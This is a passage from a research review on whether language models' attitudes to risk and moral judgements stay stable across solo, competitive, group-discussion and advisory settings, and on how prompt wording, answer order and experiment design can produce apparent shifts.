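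A non-significant result does not rule out a change, but the size of the experiment limits how large a change it is likely to have missed. If a model enters 20% of hands and the hands are roughly independent, the rate in one session has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two averages of 30 sessions then has a standard error of about 1 point. The experiment would usually have detected a shift of 3 or 4 points but could easily have missed one of 1 or 2. To claim equivalence, Rong and colleagues would have had to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the true difference was no larger.

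The two significant shifts don't necessarily count against stable attitudes either. At each decision, a model saw only the current hand and had no record of earlier ones. A player that follows one fixed rule will still enter more hands when fewer rivals have raised ahead of it. GPT-5.4 moved from a table with five bold copies of itself to one with five less active opponents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved in the opposite direction. Both could have shifted as they did without changing how they would play any particular hand. Comparing their decisions in matching situations would settle this, and Rong and colleagues have published the complete logs.

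The profiles are ambiguous in the same way. Entering many hands can reflect a liking for risk, a belief that the hands are good, or poor play. When playing against copies of itself, every model won about 17% of hands, as six equal players must. Against other models, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8.1%, so bold play helped, at least in winning hands. A risk-neutral player that read its opponents well might have played just as boldly.

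Poker is a multi-agent setting because the players react to each other's actions, and the poker results are the only support so far for the stable view outside the single-agent setting. But the players are rivals who do not exchange arguments or have to agree on anything, so the results do not show what happens when models deliberate together, as o4-mini did in the investment experiment.

### Reasoning models and the wording of a gamble

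A stable attitude should also stay the same when the wording changes. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles and compared them with 360 people and with an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. They reversed the order of the options, presented outcomes as gains or losses, and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. They also replaced stated odds with a list of past outcomes. For example, instead of stating a 70% chance of 100 dollars, a prompt might list 20 past outcomes, 15 of which were 100 dollars.

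The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems, chose much like the maximiser of expected payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximiser's. Reasoning models' choices changed little with the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, or a request for an explanation. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to all three changes. When a history of outcomes replaced the stated odds, the leading reasoning models' choices changed moderately and the conversational models' choices changed a great deal.

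The difference between the groups seems to come from training. Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical counterpart behaved like a reasoning model. But the open reasoning models were less robust than the commercial ones, and most moved far from expected-payoff choices when they had to infer the odds from a history.

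This supports the view that reasoning models have stable attitudes to risk, but it weakens the idea that each model has its own character. A model that calculates expected payoffs and picks the highest will make the same choice under any rewording that leaves the calculation unchanged. Models that do this will all look risk-neutral, and therefore alike. The differences that Sun and colleagues found appeared in tasks that did not state the odds, so the models could not do this calculation. A model could therefore be risk-neutral about lotteries and still have a characteristic level of caution about patients. Some differences also remain when the odds are stated. The certainty equivalents that Mikaelson and colleagues measured show that some recent models changed their choices when a person received the payoff.

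Ge and colleagues also give a reason to distrust any single number for risk attitude. They fitted two versions of a standard model of choice to the same human answers. Both versions contain a parameter that equals 1 for a risk-neutral chooser and approaches 0 for a very risk-averse one. The estimate for people was 0.87 in one version, close to most of the language models, and 0.04 in the other, though the two versions fitted about equally well. The estimates differed because the versions handled losses and randomness differently. Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on broad comparisons and treat the exact estimates with caution.

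### Whether models have a utility function

A more ambitious argument holds that attitudes to risk are one part of a coherent system of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and several times over. Then they fitted a model that gives every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

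Pr(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more they resemble those of an agent with a single scale of value.

The fit improved with model size. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Most of these choices concern values and politics and are not evidence about risk. But Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, and compared the utility of each lottery with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrank in more capable models. A model with no gap uses the same scale of value for sure things and gambles, which a stable attitude to risk requires. It can still be risk-averse about money, as it would be if its utility were the square root of money.

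Later work confirms that such scales predict new answers of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, and these predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. It is less clear whether the scales predict other behaviour. In free-form questions, the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to make models work harder by using outcomes the models preferred, but this had no reliable effect, and Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in choices that models actually made.

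Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged the claim that models' preferences are coherent. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements from the earlier set and wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A sequence passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of sequences without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with model size.

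The criterion is strict, since one small dip among seven values counts as a failure. It also relies on other models, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the versions and GPT-5.5 checked their order. Still, even when a model's choices among fixed statements can be predicted accurately, its preferences may not extend sensibly to slightly different statements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about amounts of money. They asked models how much a person would pay for various items and how much would make that person indifferent to swapping one for another. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the finding is more relevant to a model that acts for a client than to the model's own attitudes.

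### Steady because unresponsive

Ajayi and colleagues' test has a gap that also matters for research on risk. A model that ignored the improvements and chose all seven versions equally often would pass it, which is why they also measured whether the choices rose at all. Similarly, a model that always takes the sure amount is perfectly consistent, but its choices don't show a stable attitude to risk. A stable attitude means a certainty equivalent that stays the same, and this can't be determined from the choices of a model that never switches to the gamble.

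The models that Sun and colleagues tested made more cautious decisions as their own danger ratings rose. Most of the poker-playing models also responded to higher stakes. Rong and colleagues raised the big blind in steps from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips while everyone still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced its participation by an average of 4.75 percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, with a slope of 0.26 points per step, and it also played the same way when it alone had fewer chips. Rong and colleagues point out that such a model may be well calibrated or may be ignoring information that ought to matter. The correct response isn't obvious, because caution can also lose chips, and a player who folds a big blind of 200 gives up a fifth of its starting 1,000.

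Taking the same risk whatever the odds can be correct. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which players bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. People bet about 25% of their points when six boxes in ten had the likelier colour, and much more when the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. If a correct guess wins as much as a wrong one loses, even a bet with a 60% chance of winning gains an average of 0.2 points per point staked, so a risk-neutral player should always bet the maximum. Both models scored close to a strategy of that kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and scored worse than people did.

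An experiment can distinguish an attitude to risk from a habit only if it includes a case in which no attitude to risk could justify the habitual choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case in a game for six players. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with probability p. If all six pay an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal at p = ½, so a risk-neutral group should pay nothing when p is below ½ and exactly 120 in total when p is above ½.

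Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, whether low or high. Strong risk aversion could explain that, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing. But it can't explain payments at p = 0, where no catastrophe can happen and a contribution helps nobody. Average payments at p = 0 were 20.9 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 18.0 for Qwen3-235B and 37.4 for Grok 4.20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. Results from p = 0.9 alone might have made most of the models look prudent.

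Part of this behaviour came from the prompt, which stated that the group must reach the target but not what an individual player should aim for. When Huynh and colleagues rewrote it in neutral terms, most models' payments at zero risk changed little. When they added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its payment at zero risk to 0.3 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 1.4, while Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7. With that addition, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at 90%, and was the only model to shift from paying little to paying the equal share.

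Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna paid almost the same amount in the game whatever the risk, and ignorance of the odds does not explain this. In separate questions, they mostly identified which strategy earned more on average, and changed their answer as the risk changed. A very risk-averse player might also pay the same amount throughout, knowing that keeping the money earns more on average but preferring to be safe. Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games per condition. At least two of the five models were also versions without reasoning, so the pattern may be less common among models that work through the problem first.

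Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk once they had a clear goal, but about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Both explanations remain possible for these two models. A higher target would help to separate the explanations. If an equal share cost 38 of a player's 40 units and the risk was 10%, a model weighing the risk would keep the money unless it was extremely risk-averse, while a model that only divides the target by six would still pay.

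## The case that groups of models choose what their members would not

The evidence for stable attitudes comes from models that worked alone or competed with each other. Models that have to agree on something may behave differently. On this third view, exchanging messages can lead a group to a choice that few of its members would have made alone, so testing the members one at a time gives the wrong answer about the group. The idea comes from research on people, which began with studies of risky choices.

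### Risky shift and group polarisation in people

In the 1960s, psychologists found that group discussion often made people accept greater risks than they had accepted separately, an effect known as the risky shift. It is one kind of choice shift, a difference between what group members choose separately and what they choose in or after a discussion. Later experiments found that discussion could also make groups more cautious and shift choices unrelated to risk. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) mentions hundreds of experiments, some of which found more hostility to outsiders, more lenient punishments or more extreme political attitudes.

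The general pattern is group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already favoured. Measuring it requires a neutral point. Suppose three people would put 55%, 60% and 65% of a fund into shares, an average of 60%, and 50% counts as neutral. The group has polarised if its average rises to 70% after discussion, and has become less extreme if the average falls to 52%.

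The effect has two main explanations. According to persuasive arguments theory, people who agree usually have different reasons for agreeing. One member may like shares because the fund has decades to grow, and another because inflation erodes cash. After the discussion each knows both reasons, so both favour shares more strongly. Social comparison theory attributes the effect to norms. Where people admire boldness, members want to be at least as bold as the others, and discussion shows them how bold the others are.

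Both explanations suggest that a group should shift whenever its members start on the same side. Gabbay and colleagues found an exception when they asked groups of three people to discuss bets on American football. Each bet was on whether the favourite would win by more than a margin that bookmakers had set to make both outcomes about equally likely. Groups that backed the favourite moved towards larger bets, but those that backed the underdog showed no significant shift.

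The researchers' explanation is that a group bets money but discusses probabilities. Suppose a bettor values a wager w at its average gain minus α times its variance, where α measures her dislike of risk. If she thinks the bet will win with probability p, her best wager is

w = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p)).

With α = 0.067, wagers of 2, 7 and 12 dollars correspond to probabilities of about 63%, 80% and 87%. The member who would bet 7 dollars is therefore much closer in belief to the one who would bet 12 than to the one who would bet 2. If those two agree first and form a majority, the group bets about 9.50 dollars instead of the average of 7. The group takes more risk although nobody's attitude to risk has changed. The researchers argue that, for underdogs, fans tend to discuss who will win the game instead of who will beat the margin. This spaces their beliefs more evenly, so the effect mostly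 disappears.

How a group discusses a question can determine whether it shifts at all. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites evidence that a suitable structure can make even like-minded groups less extreme. Groups of copies of one model are a special case, because the copies have the same training and none knows anything the others don't. But a sampled answer contains only some of the arguments the model could produce, so one copy's message can still add a reason missing from another's answer.

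### How neutral members produce a biased population

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that copies of a model can reach an outcome their separate answers do not reveal. In its naming game, two players drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt for a player's next turn lists both players' words and the scores from its last five rounds, but does not describe the population or how partners are chosen. Players are not rewarded for agreement across the whole population, yet almost every population ends up using a single word.

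In each game, players chose between two words with known social meaning, such as "White" and "African". The researchers ran the game with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and each population consisted of copies of one model. Because a player's choice depends only on its memory, they could study large populations without querying thousands of copies. With two words and up to five remembered rounds, there are 1,365 possible memories. The researchers gave each model all of them, stored the probability of each word, and drew from these probabilities to simulate populations of two to around 10,000 players. The simulations closely matched games they ran directly with the models.

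They measured a model's individual bias by its first choice, when its memory was empty, and a population's collective bias by the share of runs that ended on each word. In populations of 24, the two often differed. Llama and GPT-4o populations amplified a slight preference for "Mexican" over "American". With "White" and "African", players of both models were neutral at first, but their populations favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", populations tended to settle on "gay" although players initially preferred "straight". For Llama, this reversal appeared only with six or more players. Similar first choices could also lead to opposite results. All four models were about equally inclined to choose "her" or "his" at first, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

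The effect of group size is easiest to see in GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African":

| Players | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The researchers call a model neutral if its first choice deviates from an even split by less than one percentage point. Even if each answer had a 51% chance of being "African", a majority vote among 1,000 separate answers would favour it only about three times in four, so the interaction must have had some effect.

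A model's first choice shows how it responds to only one of the 1,365 possible memories, the empty one. A model may be neutral when its memory is empty but choose "African", say, 55% of the time when it has encountered "African" and "White" equally often. As players' memories fill up, "African" becomes slightly more common in them, and players choose it more often still. In a population of three, a few early matches on "White" can fill every player's memory with that word before the preference for "African" has much effect. In a population of 1,000, such accidents average out, so the preference determines which word the population settles on.

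Flint and colleagues describe very large populations with an equation for xₖ, the share of players whose memory is in state k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The term −xₖ accounts for players who leave state k when a new round changes their memory. Other players enter state k after meeting a partner. A player in state i meets a partner in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the meeting leaves the player in state k. The population stops changing when players enter each state as fast as they leave it, which almost always means that every memory contains only one word.

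The researchers then tested whether a small departure from each of these two end states would grow or die out. For most models and word pairs, either only the favoured word's end state was stable, or both were stable but a population that started with empty memories moved towards the favoured one. But large Llama populations never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

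This strongly supports the claim that a group can choose what its members would not choose at first. It is also compatible with stable dispositions, because each player follows a fixed rule, which the researchers measured by testing one model at a time. The model's answers to all possible memories predict the population's choice well, though its first answer does not.

The words do not differ in payoff, however, and players earn points only by matching. If a partner says "African" with probability p, saying it too earns 150p − 50 points on average, so players do better by saying the more common word. A group choosing between a sure 40 and a bet has a reason besides matching to prefer one option, and a slight lean toward the other might not outweigh it. The game also involves almost no discussion. In a version where players added short justifications, populations still developed new biases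 that grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

### Moral judgements after six rounds of discussion

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, studied models that exchanged arguments. The models rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the benefit of others. They did not choose between lotteries or put money at risk, but the experiment is relevant because it compares the same models' moral judgements alone and after a discussion.

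The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and two reasoning models, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as the neutral point. In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds and ended each message with a rating. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating. In the main set of dilemmas, a higher rating was more utilitarian, meaning that the model gave more weight to the total benefit than to the rule against causing harm.

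Ratings have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 need not mean the same as the step from 5 to 6. The researchers therefore used an ordered logistic regression like that of Sun and colleagues. Theirs replaces the danger rating with a variable that is 1 for a group member and 0 for a solo model, and adds terms for differences between dilemmas. A positive coefficient β on that variable means that groups gave higher ratings. The odds of a rating above any given level are e^β times as high in groups as for solo models.

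Across all the main dilemmas, β was 0.31, which multiplies the odds by about 1.36. For personal dilemmas, which involve direct harm such as pushing one person to save five, β was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. If a solo model gave a rating of 5 or more in 30% of runs, a β of 0.31 would raise that share to 37%, and a β of 0.59 would raise it to 44%.

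Pairs and triads did not differ significantly from each other. All six models shifted in the utilitarian direction, with estimates from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads. Its result is also the least robust. The regression has no term for the conversation, so it treats members who have read each other's messages as independent. If a triad's three members really count as one observation, the standard error could be up to √3 times as large. GPT-4.1's z-score might then fall from 3.35 to 1.9, just short of significance. The z-score for personal dilemmas across all models would fall from 11.7 to 6.8 at worst, which is still very strong evidence.

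On personal dilemmas, the models all leaned towards disapproval when working alone, with average ratings from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. Discussion made them more approving, whereas group polarisation in the usual sense would have made them disapprove more. The result is therefore hard to explain with persuasive arguments theory, since members who disapprove should mostly have raised reasons to disapprove.

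The direction of the group effect also depended on the type of dilemma. In a separate set of dilemmas that compared harmful actions with harmful failures to act, Qwen2.5 groups rated actions lower than solo models did, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups rated failures to act lower. The results therefore don't show that discussion makes models more utilitarian in general.

### Consequences, norms or inaction

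People also become more utilitarian in groups. To find out whether models do so for the same reason, Keshmirian and colleagues used a set of moral dilemmas based on the CNI model, which divides moral judgement into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a preference for inaction (I). The dilemmas vary in whether acting or not acting brings the greater benefit, and in whether a moral norm supports or opposes the more beneficial option. Someone more sensitive to consequences accepts an action more readily when it does good and less readily when it does harm. Someone less sensitive to norms accepts more forbidden actions, and someone with a weaker preference for inaction accepts more actions of every kind.

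Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues that attributes the shift in human groups only to greater sensitivity to consequences. When Keshmirian's team combined the six models, ratings rose significantly in only one of the four types of dilemma, the one where acting did the most good and no norm opposed it (β = 0.33, p = 0.045). They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people.

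The CNI model itself casts doubt on that interpretation. It gives the probability of accepting a beneficial action as C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) if a norm forbids the action, and adds (1 − C)N if the norm supports it. If N = I = 0.5, raising C from 0.3 to 0.4 increases acceptance from 47.5% to 55% when a norm forbids the action, but only from 82.5% to 85% when a norm supports it. Greater sensitivity to consequences should therefore have the larger effect where a norm forbids the action, but the combined results show no significant change there.

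The researchers describe different mechanisms for different models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a norm when this produced the best outcome, while QwQ groups favoured the best outcome more generally. This variety is the researchers' main reason for saying that model groups differ from human ones. But the signs of the published estimates do not consistently match these descriptions. The rise they describe has a positive estimate for GPT-4.1 and negative estimates for QwQ and Llama 3.3.

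A second questionnaire has the same problem. It measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to use harm as a means. According to the text, discussion increased equal concern overall, but the estimates for five of the six models are negative. For willingness to harm, five of the estimates are positive. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that most models became more willing to cause harm and no more impartial. Until someone resolves the discrepancy between the text and the signs of the estimates, the shift on personal dilemmas is much better established than any explanation of it.

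One explanation of the human shift is that being with others reduces stress and negative emotion. The tone of the models' arguments fits this explanation. An automatic classifier labelled 39% of the solo models' arguments as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 19% of the groups' arguments. But models may write more politely to a colleague than in private, whatever judgement they are supporting, so the change in tone may not have caused the change in ratings.

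### Whether solo models had equal room to reflect

Models in groups had much more room to reflect than solo models. A solo model wrote one argument before its rating. A member of a pair wrote six messages, read six from its partner and then wrote a reflection. A member of a triad read twelve messages from others. Keshmirian and colleagues describe no condition in which a solo model reconsidered its own argument over as many rounds. The group prompt also asked for a consensus and told members to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it, while the solo prompt did neither.

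In a conversation that the researchers publish in full, two models discuss a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. The first rating is 2, and the models raise their ratings in small steps, never lowering them, until both reach 6. In the private reflections, one gives a 7 and the other a 6. After the fourth message they mostly repeat earlier points about coercion and limiting harm, so new arguments explain little of the later increases. This one example may not be typical, but it suggests that a single model that repeatedly reconsidered its own answer might drift in the same way.

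The results for Qwen3 and QwQ are some evidence against this explanation. These reasoning models work through a problem before answering even when alone, yet their estimated shifts were 1.23 and 0.69. More time to think may therefore not be enough to produce the effect. A solo model with six rounds of revision would be a better test, since thinking before answering is different from revising an answer.

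### Bets and investments

Few published experiments seem to compare the same models' choices between lotteries or investments before and after a discussion. Barkett and colleagues reported an escalation rate of 99.2% in investment conversations between peers, but they did not test the models alone with the same prompt.

Developers have built systems in which models discuss investments, but for a different purpose. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), specialists in company accounts, market sentiment and valuation debate which stocks to choose. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a larger system modelled on an investment committee. Its agents use 21 methods of building a portfolio, review each other's work and vote, and one agent is assigned to disagree. When specialists contribute different information, the group may choose differently because it is better informed. *AlphaAgents* reports backtests,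 which calculate how the chosen stocks would have performed in the past. Those returns depend on the market as well as on how much risk the group took, so they can't show whether discussion led the models to take more risk.

In the closest experiment on risk, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in a game of searching for food near a predator (*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*). Each player chooses a location from 1 to 9. A player who reaches location x safely earns x² points, which is 9 points at location 3 and 81 at location 9. A player who is attacked loses 10 points at any location. Attacks are more likely at higher-numbered locations, and players have to learn how likely from experience.

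Each copy of the model first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each player predicted the other's choice and then chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint between their choices. The game doubled the points won or lost and split them equally, so each player had the same amount at stake at a given location as when playing alone. The players reacted to each other's behaviour but did not discuss their choices.

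Models with no assigned personality took almost the same risk in pairs as alone. The predator caught solo players in 23.8% of rounds and pairs in 23.3%. The average choice was slightly more cautious in pairs, at 4.01 compared with 4.26 alone, but the average location the pairs visited was 4.19, probably because the game rounded half steps upwards. People shifted about as little, from 4.94 alone to 4.85 in pairs.

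Copies of the model behaved too much alike for the researchers to study compromise. They therefore wrote personas that made players averse to risk, neutral or fond of it, and paired them in four combinations. Across these pairs, the average choice rose slightly, from 5.48 to 5.63. The averages for each persona and each combination show where the change came from:

| Pair | Average choice alone | Average choice in pairs | Change |
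|---|---|---|---|
| Both fond of risk | 7.18 | 6.93 | −0.25 |
| Fond of risk and neutral | 5.82 | 5.76 | −0.06 |
| Fond of risk and averse | 5.15 | 5.67 | +0.52 |
| Neutral and averse | 3.78 | 4.14 | +0.36 |

(The solo figures assume that players with the same persona behaved alike before pairing, whichever partner they later received.)

Both pairs moved towards the middle of the scale, which is also the opposite of group polarisation. Polarisation would have made the two risk-seeking players bolder together, and the neutral and risk-averse players more cautious. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, published in September 2026, had a similar result in a simulation of group opinions, finding more discussion but not the predicted rise in polarisation. In Rong and colleagues' poker experiment, the two models that changed their style among rivals moved apart, whereas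 polarisation moves members of a group in the same direction.

The small overall rise in risk came from unequal compromise. Within each persona pair, the more cautious player moved about 0.67 locations towards its partner, while the bolder one moved 0.36 towards the cautious one. In human pairs, the bold member moved more, by 0.54 locations compared with 0.34 for the cautious member. The models also adjusted less from round to round. For each location that separated the partners, a model moved 0.08 locations closer in the next round, while a person moved 0.37.

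Even these modest changes may not be due to the partner. The paired rounds always came after 120 solo rounds, and players who kept learning might have moved towards the middle anyway. The predator had caught risk-seeking solo players in 58% of rounds, which gave them a good reason to take less risk. The midpoint rule also creates an incentive to exaggerate. A player who wants the pair to visit location 4 and expects its partner to choose 6 should choose 2, so its choice no longer reveals the risk it prefers. Okada and colleagues estimate that 42% of the persona players gave their partner's preference no weight or moved against it. A control group that played all 180 rounds alone would show how much of the change was due to learning, and a group that exchanged messages before choosing would test whether arguments move models towards risk.

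## The case that many reported shifts come from the experiment's design

Sceptics argue that an experiment's design can create a difference between settings, through choices such as how researchers word the prompt, score the answers or count the runs. Okada and colleagues, for example, always ran the solo rounds before the paired ones, so a change caused by learning could look like an effect of being paired. Sceptics can accept that models may choose differently across settings and still hold that most published comparisons cannot show whether they do.

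### What changes along with the setting

Experimenters who change a model's role from investor to adviser usually rewrite the whole prompt. As an adviser, the model gets a client, a longer text and often a request to explain its answer, and it responds with a recommendation instead of a sum of money. Barkett and colleagues changed the instructions, the budget and the definition of escalation along with the role, so their results can't isolate the effect of the role.

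An experiment on moral choices, not on risk, shows how much a few words of advisory phrasing can do. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. They used the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Their prompt mentioned the problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and allowed only yes or no, plus the number of deaths. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study and then changed one part of the prompt at a time, with 100 runs of each version. GPT-4o answered as follows:

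| Version of the prompt | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Original | 14% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% |
| Full description of the dilemma instead of its name | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% |

In the original version, 17% of the answers were no, and the remaining 69% were refusals or unclear. Himmelreich concludes that the advisory question triggered safety refusals, which the earlier study wrongly reported as a moral stance. A researcher who asked for a judgement in one setting and for advice in another would have found a gap of 85 percentage points.

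His explanation needs some qualification, because GPT-4o always said yes to the fully described version, which apparently kept the words "Should I". The advisory question therefore lowered the rate only when the prompt just named the dilemma. Refusals don't explain the whole gap either. Even if every unclear answer is counted as a yes, 17% of the answers to the original prompt were a plain no, compared with at most 1% when the question was about permissibility.

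The two questions also differ in meaning, since an adviser may consider an act permissible and still advise against it. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people requires pushing someone to their death, GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible in 92% of runs but said yes in at most 7% when the user asked whether to do it. Some of what looks like an effect of wording may therefore be a real difference between judging and advising.

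Asking for an explanation can create a similar problem in choices about risk. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, most conversational models came closer to maximising expected payoff when they had to add one sentence of explanation than when they gave only their choice. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away from that maximum again. A study that asked the investor only for a choice, but asked the adviser for a recommendation with reasons, could therefore find a shift in these models even if the role had no effect.

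Results can also vary with the date of testing. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the rate was 14% in 100 runs, although the prompt and the listed version of the model were the same. The drop is more than four standard errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model's weights, but he could not confirm this. A researcher who tested the model alone on the first date and as an adviser on the second might have wrongly attributed the 16-point drop to the adviser role. Running all the settings in random order during the same session would prevent this.

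### Wording within a single setting

A model's answer can also depend on which option counts as "yes". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models' decisions changed with the question's wording. According to 404 Media, the difference between yes and no wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for four models. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the later training that companies use to turn a model into a chatbot.

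A bias toward saying no would also distort a test of risk attitude. The model would look cautious when asked "Should I take the bet?" and bold when asked "Should I take the sure 40?" Two settings that phrase the question differently would then appear to produce different attitudes to risk.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, disputes that such results show a change in moral judgement. In a yes/no question, "no" is a verdict, a particular word and usually the last option, so a single version of the question can't show which of these the model is responding to. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o-mini favoured "yes" in every version of the trolley prompt, including one that reversed the meanings of yes and no. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and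 "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements.

Group experiments are open to the same objection. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes a simulation in which four agents started with opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discussed a question until they agreed. Polarisation would have raised their average above its starting value of 1.5. The simulation covered 24 configurations, each combining one model with particular prompt wordings. The mean shift was −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between configurations. The standard error is about 0.11, so the shift is indistinguishable from zero. Under one wording of the agents' profiles, however, the mean shift was −0.44. Researchers who used only that wording might have reported that discussion makes models more moderate.

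The −0.44 is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence. If about five of the 24 configurations used that wording, the average for that wording has a standard error of 0.25, so chance could explain why it differs from the overall result.

The same work provides firmer evidence from a game about cooperation, which does not measure risk attitude. In each period, four players received 20 credits and chose how many to put into a shared project. The researchers added one sentence to every player's profile and tested 26 wordings of it. A sentence about disliking having less than the others had no reliable average effect on how often players contributed, but half of its wordings moved contributions opposite to the predicted direction. The effects of single wordings ranged from −1.18 to +0.76 standard deviations. A sentence about matching what others were expected to give raised the contribution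 rate by 12 percentage points when placed at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning.

Strong effects survived these changes. When the sentence told players to take the option that left them the most credits, the contribution rate fell by 78.6 points. All 26 wordings lowered it, and moving the sentence changed the effect by only 0.2 points. Doubts about wording therefore matter most for small and moderate differences between settings. A very large difference is unlikely to come from the choice of synonyms, though it could still come from an instruction that appears in only one setting.

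An instruction can even produce what looks like group influence. In another simulation from the same work, 16 players moved between tables and learned after each period what the others at their last table had contributed. When their profiles included a sentence about doing what people around them did, contributions rose by 1.76 credits on average. Players with the sentence already gave more in the first period, before anyone had seen another player's contribution (7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 without it). The sentence alone, rather than cooperation spreading from player to player, could therefore account for most of the rise. A prompt that tells models they belong to a team might have a similar effect, which researchers would wrongly attribute to discussion if they compared only final choices. They could detect this by recording each model's answer before it reads any messages.

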